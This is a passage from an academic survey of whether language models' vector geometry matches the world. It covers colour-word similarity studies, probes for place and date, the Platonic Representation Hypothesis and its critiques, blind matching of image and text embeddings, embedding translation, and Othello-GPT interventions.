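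The result also depends on *n* having no upper limit. Merrill and colleagues note in a footnote that with a limit, the learner can find M by repeatedly halving the range. For numbers up to a million, that takes about 20 questions.

### From the oracle to a training corpus

The theorem's learner has a large advantage over a language model because it can ask any question and always gets a true answer, whereas the model gets whichever assertions people wrote down, including false ones. But the learner's task is also harder in some ways. Merrill and colleagues allow no mistakes, though they acknowledge that a person can understand a language and still make some. A model that was right about leq() only for numbers below a trillion would fail their test. The learner also gets only assertions of sameness, while text contains other kinds of information, and the researchers leave open what those would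 add.

In these formal languages, an expression's value depends only on the surrounding text. This works for a self-contained program, but the referent of "the dog" usually depends on which dog is around. The researchers think this and other complications of natural language would make meaning harder to learn, but say they haven't proved anything about natural language.

An appendix to the paper considers how disagreement between authors, which is common in real corpora, affects the results. If all the text comes from one author, who equates two expressions only when they agree in every situation she considers possible, both theorems carry over. Merrill and colleagues then pool the text of many authors, so that the oracle returns yes if *any* author would equate the two expressions. Suppose Ann thinks sentences A and B are both false, while Ben thinks A is false and his view of B is unknown.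 The oracle returns yes whatever Ben thinks of B, because Ann equates the two sentences. But if Ben believes B, then somebody believes B and nobody believes A, and if he doesn't, nobody believes either. Even unlimited questions to this oracle can't distinguish the two cases.

Merrill and colleagues suggest that this may be a natural model of training data, which combines text from sources that contradict each other. That seems too pessimistic, because their pooled oracle gives one eccentric author the same weight as a million ordinary ones. A language model learns from how often people say things, and can learn from context who is likely to be saying them.

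## Comparisons of a model's geometry with the world when the pairing is known

Irregular distances can leave just one possible assignment of vectors to things, but this only helps if a real model's vectors are arranged like something outside the model. In the simplest experiments that test this, the researcher already knows which vector goes with which thing. She gives the model the word "red", records the activation, and pairs it with the colour red. After doing this for a list of words, she can measure how well the arrangement of the activations matches the arrangement of the things outside the model.

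### Colour words

An activation may have a thousand entries and a colour only three coordinates, so researchers can't compare the two directly. They can use representational similarity analysis, a method from neuroscience, to compare the relations between items. They make one table of how similar each pair of items is inside the model and another of how similar the same pairs are outside it, then calculate the correlation between the two tables.

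One common choice is Kendall's τ, which uses only the order of the similarities. Given any two pairs of colours, the tables either agree or disagree about which pair is more alike, and

τ = (agreements − disagreements) / comparisons.

Suppose people judge red and orange most alike, then red and blue, then orange and blue. The model's vectors give the same ranking, except that orange and blue are more alike than red and blue. The two rankings agree on two of the three comparisons, so Kendall's τ = (2 − 1)/3 = 0.33. τ is 1 when rankings agree perfectly and about 0 when they are unrelated.

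In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) used this method on 18 common colour words. Their outside arrangement came from a survey in which 51 people named 330 colour chips. For each word, they averaged the positions of the chips given that name in CIELAB, a three-dimensional colour space in which distances correspond to how different colours look. Their inside arrangements came from three models trained on text: BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA. The models received each word alone, in sentences from the web, or in fixed templates such as "i have a red skirt". The table gives τ for each model's best layer.

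| | Word alone | Web sentences | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.16 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| RoBERTa | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| ELECTRA | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.23 |

When the team shuffled the colours, the correlations were no longer significant, so the match is real, though weak. A τ of 0.24 means that the two tables agree on about 62% of comparisons, compared with 50% by chance. Most of the agreement came from broad groups. In both BERT and the colour space, violet was close to purple, lavender and pink, and far from olive and aqua. Within the groups, the order did not match consistently, so an assignment that swapped violet and purple might fit about as well as the correct one.

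Abdou and colleagues also trained a linear map to predict colour coordinates from activations. It explained about 75 percentage points more of the variation than the same kind of map trained on shuffled colours. The map can use whichever dimensions help and ignore the others, so this result looks much stronger than the τ of 0.24. Thirty or forty dimensions were enough to explain about 70% of the variation. The activations contain a good colour space, but the overall distances between activations also reflect many other things.

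Much simpler methods did nearly as well. FastText, a relative of word2vec that gives each word one fixed vector, scored 0.23. Counts of which words occur within three places of each colour word scored 0.17. Much of the structure is therefore already present in simple patterns of which words occur near each other in the text.

### People who have never seen colours

People blind from birth also have to learn about colours without seeing them. Marmor (1978), in *Age at Onset of Blindness and the Development of the Semantics*, tested 48 students. Sixteen had been totally blind since the age of six months or earlier, 16 had lost their sight later, at an average age of about 15, and 16 could see. Each student ranked all 36 pairs of nine colour names, presented on cards in print or braille, from most to least similar. Marmor then used multidimensional scaling, which places the names on a flat surface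 so that the distances between them match the judged similarities as closely as possible.

All three groups produced the colour circle, running from red through orange, yellow, green and blue to violet. The group blind from birth reversed only two neighbouring pairs, gold with yellow and purple with violet. They didn't seem to be reciting the rainbow, since ten of the 16 said they hadn't thought of it. They remembered learning about colours from conversations about things like rubies and sunsets, and from advice on how to dress.

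The circle fitted this group less well, however, accounting for 44% of the variation in their judgments, compared with 79% for the sighted students. They also differed more from one another. Marmor reports that Roger Shepard and Lynn Cooper had tested six people blind from birth and found little more than a division into warm and cool colours. In *Representation of Colors in the Blind, Color-Blind, and Normally Sighted*, a 1992 article, the rankings of all the totally blind participants fell outside the range of people with normal colour vision. A later thesis, *How the Blind “See” Colour*, again found an approximate circle. Language seems to teach blind people a good deal about how colours are related, but some learn more than others.

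Blind people also learn from language what colours are associated with, such as red with heat. Liu, van Paridon and Lupyan (2025), in *Learning about color from language*, found that word vectors trained on text predicted these associations in both blind and sighted people. The associations in the vectors came mostly from indirect evidence, in which a colour word and an adjective each occur with the same third word.

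Marmor separates two parts of a colour name's meaning: how it relates to other colour names and which colour it refers to. Her blind participants had learned the relations. She expected that if they suddenly gained sight, they still wouldn't be able to point to the colours named. This is similar to the octopus's difficulty with the coconut. A colour circle is also symmetric, like the square of four colours, so if the nine names were evenly spaced, 18 assignments of names to colours would fit equally well.

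Yet few people would deny that a blind person's word "red" refers to red. She can use it to ask which shirt is red and to understand the answer. She also has sources of meaning that a text-only model lacks, since she can hold a ruby or feel the heat of a fire, and she talks with people who can see. Her case shows that language can convey relations among colours to someone who has never seen them, but not that these relations make her word refer to red.

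### Places and dates

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, tried to extract a map from a language model. They gave Llama-2 and Pythia models news headlines and the names of places, historical figures and artworks, and recorded the activation at the last token of each. They then trained linear probes to predict latitude and longitude, or a date, from these activations, and tested the probes on items not used in training.

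The next table gives results for the largest model, Llama-2-70B. The third column is the share of variation that the probe explained. The fourth is an error score, the share of other items that the probe placed closer to an item's true position than it placed the item itself. Guessing gives an error of 0.5.

| Dataset | Names | Variation explained | Error | Error with the whole group left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
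| World places | 39,585 | 0.91 | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| US places | 29,997 | 0.86 | 0.12 | 0.19 |
| New York City places | 19,838 | 0.36 | 0.26 | 0.43 |
| Historical figures | 37,539 | 0.84 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Songs, films and books | 31,321 | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| News headlines | 28,389 | 0.75 | 0.18 | 0.20 |

These are impressive numbers for a text-only model, and more flexible probes barely improved on them. Larger models did better than smaller ones.

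Gurnee and Tegmark point out that a probe could succeed even if the model had no map, because the probe could learn the geometry from its training labels. Suppose the model has one direction for "in France" and another for "in Japan", but nothing that relates the two countries in space. The probe could learn to output "46 degrees north" for the first direction and "36 degrees north" for the second. It would put every French town in the middle of France, which is close enough to score well.

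They tested this by leaving out a country during training and then testing the probe on places in it. For the other datasets they left out a state, a borough, a century, a decade or a year. The last column shows the results. The error for world places more than doubled but stayed far below 0.5. The probe tended to put a missing country in the right direction but at the wrong position. Gurnee and Tegmark treat this as weak evidence that the model has spatial features of its own and that the probe memorises how to convert the model's coordinates into latitude and longitude. They add that the model might instead have features for regions that cross borders, such as a group of neighbouring countries. That would also explain the result, though such features would already contain some geography.

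Date predictions were much more robust. Leaving a whole century out of the probe's training hardly affected its predictions for historical figures. A probe that had only memorised a date for each century would have failed on the missing one, so this is good evidence that the activations place people in chronological order.

A probe gets far more help than representational similarity analysis does. It learns from tens of thousands of names paired with their correct coordinates. It also has to find only two useful directions among the 8,192 dimensions of Llama-2-70B, so it can succeed even if most of the distances between the model's activations for cities have nothing to do with the map. As with any probe, success doesn't show that the model uses these directions.

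### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Researchers chose colours and places because they are small domains that someone had already measured. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes much more broadly that neural networks trained on different data for different purposes are converging on one statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of things. Pictures and text are like shadows of the same world, and on this hypothesis better models recover more of that world.

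To test this, they took images from Wikipedia with their captions. A vision model processed the images and a language model the captions, which gave two arrangements of the same items. They compared these with a measure called mutual nearest neighbours. For each item *i*, let A(*i*) be the *k* items closest to it in the first arrangement and B(*i*) the *k* closest in the second. With *n* items, the score is

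(1/*n*) × Σᵢ |A(*i*) ∩ B(*i*)| / *k*.

If *k* is 10 and an image shares three of its ten nearest neighbours with its caption, that item contributes 0.3. The score is the average over all items. Two unrelated arrangements of *n* items would score *k*/(*n* − 1) on average, or about 0.01 when *n* is 1,024.

The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbourhoods resembled those of the vision models. Among 78 vision models, those that solved more tasks also resembled one another more. Huh and colleagues attribute this to the demands of training. They argue that fewer ways of representing the data are good enough for many tasks than for a few, so models that can do more tasks have fewer ways to differ.

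*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that some measures of similarity rise with model size even when there is no real similarity to detect. Larger models have longer vectors, and when vectors are long and samples are few, unrelated data can look similar by chance. In this test, some vectors had eight times as many entries as there were image–caption pairs. Larger models also have more layers. Researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score, and the highest of a thousand chance scores tends to exceed the highest of a hundred. RoBERTa's score of 0.33 for isolated colour words also came from its best layer, while its average over all layers was 0.02.

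Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by shuffling. They pair each image with a random caption and repeat the whole calculation, including the search for the best layers. After many shuffles, they set a threshold *t* that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed. They replace the observed score *s* with (*s* − *t*)/(1 − *t*), or with 0 if *s* is below *t*. A score of 0.40 with a threshold of 0.30 becomes 0.14.

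They applied this to 204 pairs of language and vision models and measured how strongly similarity still correlated with the language model's ability. For centred kernel alignment, which compares complete tables of similarities, the correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.45. For Procrustes distance, which measures the gap that remains after one arrangement is rotated to fit the other, it fell from 0.89 to 0.39. For mutual nearest neighbours, it stayed near 0.85. They conclude that models converge on which items are near which, but not on the overall geometry, and call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. A weak global trend may remain, since the two reduced correlations are still around 0.4.

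*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that this comparison changes two things at once. Mutual nearest neighbours is local and ignores exact distances, while the measures that lost their trend are global and depend on exact numbers. To separate the two differences, the paper introduces a global measure that ignores exact distances. It uses each model's minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the items. With 1,024 items, each tree has 1,023 links, and the score is the share of links that two models have in common.

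After calibration, all 204 pairs of models scored above chance on both the local and the global measure. The two scores had a correlation of 0.968, and both generally rose with model size. You et al. then required the distances to match as well, by reducing the weight of each shared link according to how much its length differed between the two models.

| Effect of a mismatch in length | Local score kept | Global score kept |
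|---|---|---|
| a 10% mismatch costs a link 9% of its weight | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| a 10% mismatch costs a link 61% of its weight | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| a 1% mismatch costs a link 63% of its weight | 5.8% | 5.5% |

Some of this decline was inevitable, because the weights can only lower a score, and nobody would expect a vision model and a language model to agree on distances to within 1%. The more informative result is that the advantage of larger models shrank as the requirement became stricter. Larger models share more of the pattern of links, but their distances still don't match exactly.

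This affects how far relations can determine what vectors stand for. Four colours at positions 0, 1, 4 and 6 on a line allowed only one assignment when all the distances had to match. If we keep only each colour's nearest neighbour, red goes with yellow and green with blue, and eight assignments fit. The minimum spanning tree links red to yellow, yellow to green, and green to blue, so two assignments fit, the original and its reverse. A thousand items with ten neighbours each form a much more distinctive pattern than four colours. But real models share only part of that pattern, and there is no formula for how much of it is enough.

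*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) also raises a philosophical objection to inferring from models' shared structure that they capture reality. It accepts that the arrangements of different models align, but denies that the models could be converging on a statistical model of reality, because it holds that what Huh and colleagues describe is not a representation. Huh and colleagues can reply that models converge on a representation *of* the statistics of events, as they say elsewhere in their paper.

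Landau and Keren raise a more serious difficulty, that the hypothesis has no criterion for what fixes a representation's content. They also suspect that some of the alignment reflects the growing number of chance correlations in larger models. Calibration largely addresses that suspicion for neighbourhoods, but it doesn't supply the missing criterion. If a caption and a photograph of a dog have similar neighbours in two models, both models may represent dogs, or both may be sensitive to something that appears with dogs in Wikipedia articles, such as leashes and lawns.

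### Matching the world by matching the text

People write about the world, so the statistics of text mirror it to some extent. This gives each of these results a second explanation. Iwan Williams (2025) sets it out for colours in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* A model's vectors may correspond to the way people use words like "turquoise" and "navy". If that usage mirrors the colours themselves, the vectors will correspond to the colours too, but only as a side effect. The structure of the text would then explain the model's success.

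Some of the findings about colour words support this explanation. Simple counts of neighbouring words had some of the structure of colour space. Abdou and colleagues found that a colour word's vector matched its colour less well if the word tended to occur in set combinations with other words. White wine is yellow and red cabbage is purple, so phrases like these are a poor guide to colour. We would expect this result if the vectors follow usage and match colours only as far as usage does.

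The match comes through text, but this doesn't prove that it is only a match with text. Human vision depends on patterns of light on the retina, which mirror the arrangement of objects in front of the eye. A person's visual states therefore match both the light and the objects, but we say that she sees a table, not a pattern on her retina. We need an explanation of why her states are about the objects rather than the light, and it may or may not apply to a language model. Comparing distances can't provide this explanation, because the distances match in both cases. Williams thinks the answer depends on which correspondence the model exploits to succeed at its tasks, and finding that out requires interventions and an account of the tasks.

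### The experimenter's pairing

In all these experiments, the researchers supplied the pairing. Abdou's team put the vector for "red" in the same row as the colour red because they knew what the word meant. Gurnee and Tegmark gave their probes the coordinates of Los Angeles along with its name. Huh and colleagues used captions that Wikipedia's editors had already matched to images. The results show that the correct pairing fits, but the claim that relations determine reference also requires that it fit better than the alternatives.

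Shuffling doesn't establish this, because it compares the correct pairing only with typical wrong ones. There are about 6.4 quadrillion ways to pair 18 words with 18 colours. If the correct pairing scored higher than 99.9% of them, more than six trillion wrong pairings could still score as high or higher. Many of these would be small changes to the correct one, such as exchanging violet and purple, but others might be wrong about nearly every word. Researchers have to withhold the correct pairing to find out whether it fits the relations better than every wrong one.

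## Matching experiments in which the pairing is withheld

Researchers can give a computer program the distances among a set of symbols and the distances among a set of items, with all names removed, and have it pair the two sets. They use the correct pairing only to score the result. The program is in nearly the same position as Bender and Koller's octopus when it has a coconut, a rope and a nail in front of it and must work out which word goes with which. If the program succeeds, the relations were enough to single out the correct pairing. This is the closest laboratory test of whether relations can fix what symbols stand for.

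The program still gets a large hint, because the researchers pick two lists that belong together, such as ten nouns and photographs of the same ten kinds of thing. The program never has to work out whether the symbols are about colours or cities, which was the problem that irregular distances couldn't solve. The experiments test only whether relations are enough to find the right pairing within a domain the researchers have already chosen.

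### The quadratic assignment problem

Let X(*i*, *j*) be the distance between items *i* and *j*, and let Y(*a*, *b*) be the distance between symbols *a* and *b*. An assignment π gives each item *i* its own symbol, π(*i*). The program looks for the assignment with the lowest cost, where

cost(π) = Σ (X(*i*, *j*) − Y(π(*i*), π(*j*)))²

and the sum runs over all pairs of items. In words, take two items and see how far apart they are, see how far apart their symbols are, square the difference, and add up the results for every pair.

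In the earlier example, four colours and four vectors both lay at positions 0, 1, 4 and 6 on a line. The correct assignment gives a total squared error of 0 across the six distances. Swapping red and yellow puts four of those distances off by 1, so the error is 4. Assigning v1, v2, v3 and v4 to green, blue, red and yellow respectively gives an error of 20.

Mathematicians call this a quadratic assignment problem because every term in the sum depends on two choices. Whether "dog" fits item 3 depends on which items "cat" and "ship" are assigned to, so the program can't settle one word at a time. A computer can try all 3,628,800 assignments for ten items, but forty items allow about 8 × 10⁴⁷, and no known method finds the best one quickly in every case. If the distances are symmetric, as in the square of four colours, several assignments tie for the lowest sum.

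### Colours

Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2023), in *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures*, tried this with 93 colours. 426 people with typical colour vision and 257 with red–green colour blindness had rated pairs of these colours from 0 to 7 for how different the two looked. The researchers asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for the same ratings, describing each colour by its hex code, the six-character code that web designers use.

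Their program minimised the Gromov–Wasserstein distance, which is the same quantity except that the program may divide a colour among several partners and give each a probability. The team ran it 500 times from random starting points and kept the run with the smallest distance. They counted a colour as matched if its most probable partner was the same colour. Guessing would match one colour in 93, or 1.1%.

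| Compared with people who have typical colour vision | Correlation, pairing known | Colours matched, pairing withheld |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 91.4% |
| LAB colour space | 0.71 | 4.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 11.8% |
| RGB colour space | 0.60 | 5.4% |
| People with red–green colour blindness | 0.57 | 7.5% |

The program matched 85 of the 93 colours for GPT-4 but only four for LAB, a formula designed to predict how different colours look, although LAB's correlation was nearly as high. A good correlation under the correct pairing is therefore a poor guide to whether that pairing can be found. Abdou and colleagues found a τ of about 0.24 for the vectors of colour words. This is weaker than any correlation in the table, even allowing for the different scales of the two coefficients, so those vectors would probably be very hard to match without being given the pairing.

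Kawakita and colleagues compared the models' answers, not their activations, and they say it is unclear whether GPT-4 represents colours internally as people do. They also point out that GPT-4 may have learned about colours from pictures. GPT-3.5, which had only text, matched 11 colours correctly, though its wrong matches tended to be with similar colours. The two models also differ in size, so pictures may not explain the difference in their results. The hex codes gave both models an advantage, since each code specifies how much red, green and blue a colour contains. But neither model can have simply computed distances from those amounts, because the RGB distances matched only five colours correctly.

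Colour-blind people are talking about red when they say "red", even though their colour judgments differ enough from other people's that the program matched only seven colours. This counts against treating a blind match as a requirement for reference.

### Photographs and nouns

Testing a claim about a model's internal states requires comparing its vectors. In *It's a (Blind) Match!*, Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025) matched the vectors of language models with those of vision models, using CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, including cats, dogs and airplanes. For each class, they averaged a vision model's vectors over many photographs and a language model's vectors over several short texts naming the class. They then tried all 3,628,800 ways of pairing the ten vision averages with the ten language averages and kept the one with the lowest mismatch score.

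The experiments covered more than 30 vision models and 27 language models, and most of the vision models scored above the 10% expected from guessing. The next table gives results for three vision models, averaged over 20 random samples of the photographs. DINOv2 was trained on images alone, DeiT on images with class labels, and CLIP on images with captions.

| Vision model | Language model | Lowest cost | Classes matched |
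|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | All-Roberta-large-v1 | 0.32 | 100% |
| DINOv2 | all-mpnet-base-v2 | 0.46 | 69.5% |
| DeiT | All-Roberta-large-v1 | 0.27 | 59.0% |
| DeiT | all-mpnet-base-v2 | 0.27 | 28.5% |
| CLIP | All-Roberta-large-v1 | 0.40 | 47.0% |
| CLIP | all-mpnet-base-v2 | 0.33 | 20.5% |

In the first result, one model had learned only from images and the other only from text, yet in all 20 samples the correct pairing fitted the two models' distances better than any of the 3,628,799 wrong ones. A DINOv2 model also reached 100% with the same language model on CINIC-10, which has higher-resolution photographs of the same ten classes. With all-mpnet-base-v2, the best DINOv2 model reached 80% on CIFAR-10.

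Other combinations did much worse. For CLIP and all-mpnet-base-v2, the best-fitting assignment got about two classes in ten right. The program had already found the lowest possible misfit between the two sets of distances, so a better search couldn't have helped. For those two models, a mostly wrong assignment fits the distances better than the correct one. Nobody could have detected the errors from the misfit, which was 0.33, almost the same as for the perfect match. DeiT had the lowest misfits, but its accuracy never got above 59%.

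An assignment can also come close to the lowest objective value and still get most classes wrong. For DINOv2 and All-Roberta-large-v1, random assignments averaged 1.81, and the lowest value was 0.32. A standard approximate method reached 0.55 but got only 38% of the classes right.

Schnaus and colleagues also tried sets of 10 to 100 classes from two larger collections. Accuracy was high for small sets and fell as the sets grew, with good matches mostly below 40 classes. These results are weaker evidence than the ones for ten classes, because the team used the correct pairing to choose which classes to include. For each size, they looked for the ten sets whose distances agreed best under that pairing. This is a fair way to show that some sets of concepts have matching relations, but not to estimate how common such sets are. CLIP did best at most sizes, but it had learned from captions, so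 people had already supplied it with pairings of images and text. Using all 100 classes left no room for selection, but the program could no longer prove that it had found the best assignment, so a poor score might be due to the search rather than the geometry.

Even the experiments with ten classes relied on labels, since the researchers had to know which photographs showed dogs before averaging them. In a further experiment, a standard algorithm sorted unlabelled photographs into ten clusters, and the program matched the clusters' centres with the ten class names, which it was still given. With DINOv2 and All-Roberta-large-v1, the program gave 51.1% of the photographs the right name. Some of the errors came from the clustering. With DeiT, which scored 45.4%, even a perfect matching of clusters to names would have given only 84.6% of the photographs the right name.

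A test in an appendix raises a different doubt, about what the matching relations consist of. The team shuffled a growing share of correctly paired images and captions, and the similarity between the two geometries fell steadily, as one would hope. It also fell steadily, from a lower starting point, when they replaced the vision model with an untrained network or with the raw pixels. They suggest that photographs of related things have similar colours, such as the green landscapes behind many animals, and that an untrained network roughly preserves the distances among its inputs. Some of the agreement between words and photographs may therefore come from backgrounds, so a program could pair "horse" with the right photographs partly because of the grass. These results don't mean that anyone could match an untrained network without being given the pairs.

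### Photographs and captions

Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone*, did without class labels and selected classes. They matched individual photographs with individual captions, using a pool in which no photograph's own caption appeared. Their method has three steps:

1. Sort each set of vectors into 30 clusters, and match the clusters by comparing the distances among them.
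2. Repeat this 30 times with different samples, and combine the results into a rough pairing of photographs and captions.
3. Find the rotation that best carries one set of vectors onto the other under this pairing, use the rotation to improve the pairing, and continue in turn.

They then tested the rotation on photographs whose captions they knew. The score is the share of other captions that land closer to a photograph than its own caption does, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect match scores 0. The average over 21 combinations of models was 0.154. It rose to 0.236 when the photographs and captions came from different collections. A CLIP model trained on 400 million pairs scored 0.0006.

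A score of 0.154 means that about 150 of 1,000 captions rank ahead of the right one. The rotation therefore identifies the kind of scene or object but not the particular picture.

A few known pairs improve matching greatly. With 20, the method of Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues equalled or beat five of seven rival methods that had 1,000. This agrees with the formal argument that geometry can determine most of the matches once something outside it has fixed a few points.

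They also found that the method works better the more similar the two geometries are, but the usual measures of that similarity require the correct pairing. Nobody can yet reliably tell from unpaired data alone whether two models are similar enough to match. The costs of 0.32 and 0.33 presented the same difficulty for ten classes.

### From one text to another

Blind matching is older than these experiments with images. In the 2010s, researchers trained word vectors separately on two languages, such as English and German, and looked for a rotation that would align the two sets. If it worked, the German vector nearest to the rotated vector for "dog" would be the one for "Hund", and they could read off a bilingual dictionary without starting from any translated words. Some trained a second network to distinguish rotated vectors from real German ones, and adjusted the rotation until the network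 no longer could. Others searched directly for a pairing that preserved the distances between words. Kordes and Dorent (2026), in *Representation Alignment from a Few Paired Data via Distilled Optimal Transport*, point out that researchers developed and tested such methods on word vectors from different languages, not across kinds of data such as text and images.

These methods typically relied on vocabularies that overlapped heavily, so that most words had a counterpart to find. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, dropped that condition. They worked with embedding models, which turn a whole passage into one vector, and gave their program, vec2vec, a million vectors from each of two models. The two sets came from different passages. The program learned to translate vectors from one model's space into the other's under three main requirements:

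- Translated vectors must be hard to distinguish from real ones.
- A vector translated there and back must end up near where it started.
- Translation must preserve the relations between pairs of vectors.

To test it, they translated the vector of a new passage and checked whether the nearest of 8,192 vectors in the other space belonged to the same passage. It did in 82% to 100% of cases for models built on different underlying networks. For one pair of models, dropping either the second or the third requirement reduced accuracy from 91% to about zero.

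The translations were good enough to reveal private information. The team took only the vectors of emails from the energy company Enron, translated them into the space of a model it could use freely, and reconstructed rough versions of the texts. For some pairs of models, up to 80% of the reconstructions revealed something about the original email. The team was in the position of Harnad's cryptologists because it already had a model whose vectors it could turn back into English.

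The method was trained on passages from web searches and Wikipedia, and its accuracy dropped to between 1% and 60% on medical records for models built on different networks. With only 10,000 vectors from one of the models, accuracy was about 1%. Training was also unreliable. Only three of 15 runs succeeded in a test with two unrelated models, and the published accuracies come from the best of several runs. Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues object to reporting only the best run because nobody can identify it without knowing the pairs. When they averaged over runs, vec2vec scored 0.41, not far from the 0.5 expected from guessing.

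The problem was the training, not the geometry. Guy Dar's *mini-vec2vec* (2025) replaced the competing networks with a simpler linear method that matches clusters first, and this method scored 0.0003 on the same data. Text embeddings share enough structure for a program to translate between them without any paired examples.

Matches between text models are the most accurate, but they provide the least evidence about reference. Harnad's learner, who has only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, would not learn what any word means from a perfect dictionary between Chinese and another unknown language. Models trained on the texts of Earth and Twin Earth would also match perfectly, although "water" refers to different substances on the two planets. A match between text models shows that people use words in similar patterns, and perhaps that the models have learned similar inferential roles.

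Matching words with photographs is more informative because a vision model's vectors depend on light that came from dogs and ships. If a program pairs the vector for "dog" with the vector for photographs of dogs, it has found a connection between the word and something that dogs caused. But the causal link to dogs runs through the camera to the vision model, and the language model contributes only an arrangement of vectors that fits the vision model's.

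### From a match to reference

Søgaard argues from these successes that language models have a form of reference. He reasons that if they had learned only syntax or inferential roles, nobody could have used them to extract bilingual dictionaries without supervision. People have done so, so he concludes that the models have learned something more.

The argument is valid, but its first premise looks false. "Dog" and "Hund" have nearly the same inferential role, so a method that compares whole patterns of roles should be able to pair them. Piantadosi and Hill, who think a system can have meanings without reference, would predict the dictionaries.

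Søgaard has better evidence in the matches with images and brain recordings. He points out that simple linear maps connect a language model's vectors to the image and brain spaces, and that accurate maps would let us decode the vectors. He concludes that they allow for semantic understanding, though he claims only a weak form of reference, to another representation of the world.

The step from decoding to understanding is the doubtful one, because researchers do the decoding. Archaeologists date a wooden beam by matching its sequence of wide and narrow tree rings against a sequence from trees of known age. The rings are irregular enough to fit in only one place, so archaeologists can assign each ring a year without being given any pairings. This gives them excellent evidence of when each ring grew, but the tree never represented those years. Likewise, a language model's vectors might be useful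 evidence for an interpreter without meaning anything to the model.

A match is also symmetric. The two sets fit equally well whichever one we call the symbols, so if fitting the photographs made a word's vector refer to them, it would also make the photographs refer to the word. Reference goes only one way, so something other than the match has to explain its direction.

A blind match gives researchers a better reason for naming a model's states. Naming a vector after reading the word "dog" relies on knowing English, whereas finding that the vector's distances fit photographs of dogs better than photographs of anything else provides an independent reason for the name. That reason is only as good as the match, and so far researchers have needed the correct pairing to check the match. They have also matched whole vectors for words, captions and passages, while a feature is usually a single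 direction. Whether features could be matched in the same way remains an open question.

Søgaard answers the comparison with tree rings by arguing that nothing in a tree uses its rings. He borrows a test from the philosopher Nicholas Shea, who holds that a correspondence gives a system's states content if the system is sensitive to the relations among those states and the correspondence directly explains how well the system performs. Søgaard thinks language models pass, because they use the distances among their vectors to draw inferences and analogies.

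Frances Egan, another philosopher, doubts that the test works. Many correlations could help explain a system's success, and she thinks that choosing the one that explains it "directly" depends on which explanation is simplest for us. If so, the content would depend on what the researchers interpreting the system find convenient. Egan would look instead to the system's proper function. Søgaard replies that a language model's function is to predict the next word and that the structure of its vectors serves this function.

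His evidence for the explanatory part of the test is that models perform better on various tasks when their geometry is more similar to that of models of other languages or to databases of facts. But good training might improve both a model's performance and the order in its geometry, without the geometry causing the better performance. To find out, researchers have to disturb the geometry and see whether performance suffers.

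## Interventions that test whether the model uses the relations

Nicholas Shea imagines a brain whose neurons differ slightly in colour. By coincidence, these differences might match some relation among things around the person, such as the order of her neighbours' ages. Even if the match were perfect, it would be absurd to say that the colours represent the ages. No process in the brain responds to a neuron's colour, so the match has no effect on what the person thinks or does.

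Williams gives names to the two parts of Shea's test for whether a system exploits a correspondence:

- **Causal sensitivity:** processing inside the system responds to the relation among the internal states.
- **Success relevance:** the system succeeds at its task because that relation matches something outside, so a worse match would mean worse performance.

The hues do not meet the condition of causal sensitivity. Other correspondences can meet it and still be irrelevant to success. Williams imagines that the distances among patterns of activity in a frog's brain happen to match the distances among some asteroids in a distant galaxy. The frog's brain may well respond to the distances among its own patterns, but the asteroids have nothing to do with whether the frog catches flies.

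Place cells in a rat's hippocampus may meet both conditions. Each cell is most active when the rat is in a particular place, and cells for neighbouring places strongly excite each other. In several models of how rats plan routes, the brain uses these connections to find the shortest way to a goal before the rat sets off. If those models are right, the choice of route depends on the connections, and the route is good because the connections match the layout of the rat's surroundings.

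### Othello boards

In the board game Othello, a player places a disc to trap a line of the opponent's discs between it and another of her own, then flips the trapped discs to her colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves to predict the next one, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. They could still train a probe to read the contents of each square from the model's activations.

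To find out whether the model used this information, they altered its activations in the middle of a game until the probe's reading changed for one square. Changing one disc changes which moves are legal. Suppose a row contains one of the player's discs, then two of the opponent's, then an empty square. The player may move to the empty square, but if the first disc were the opponent's, that row would no longer allow the move. The model's predictions shifted towards the moves that would be legal on the altered board. Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that they could change a square more simply, by adding one vector for "mine", "yours" or "empty" at every layer.

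These interventions come close to meeting both of Williams's conditions. The effect of changing one square depends on what is on the other squares, as the rules require. The processing is therefore sensitive to causal relations among the states, whether or not the angles between their vectors matter. The model's success also depends on its internal board matching the actual one, because a false internal board leads to moves that are illegal in the actual game.

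However, an Othello position is an abstract object that the moves and the rules determine completely, so the model never has to match anything that its text leaves open. The relations also don't fully determine which square is which. The opening position looks the same after a half-turn or a reflection in either diagonal, so four ways of assigning the move tokens to squares fit the rules equally well.

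Later work found limits to how the model uses the board. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found that changing the board state in the last layers didn't affect the model's choice of move, although a probe could read the board there about as accurately as anywhere. An observer can find the correspondence in those layers, but the model doesn't use it, as with the hue of Shea's neurons. The paper also suggests that the model may rely on surface statistics late in the game, when few continuations are left.

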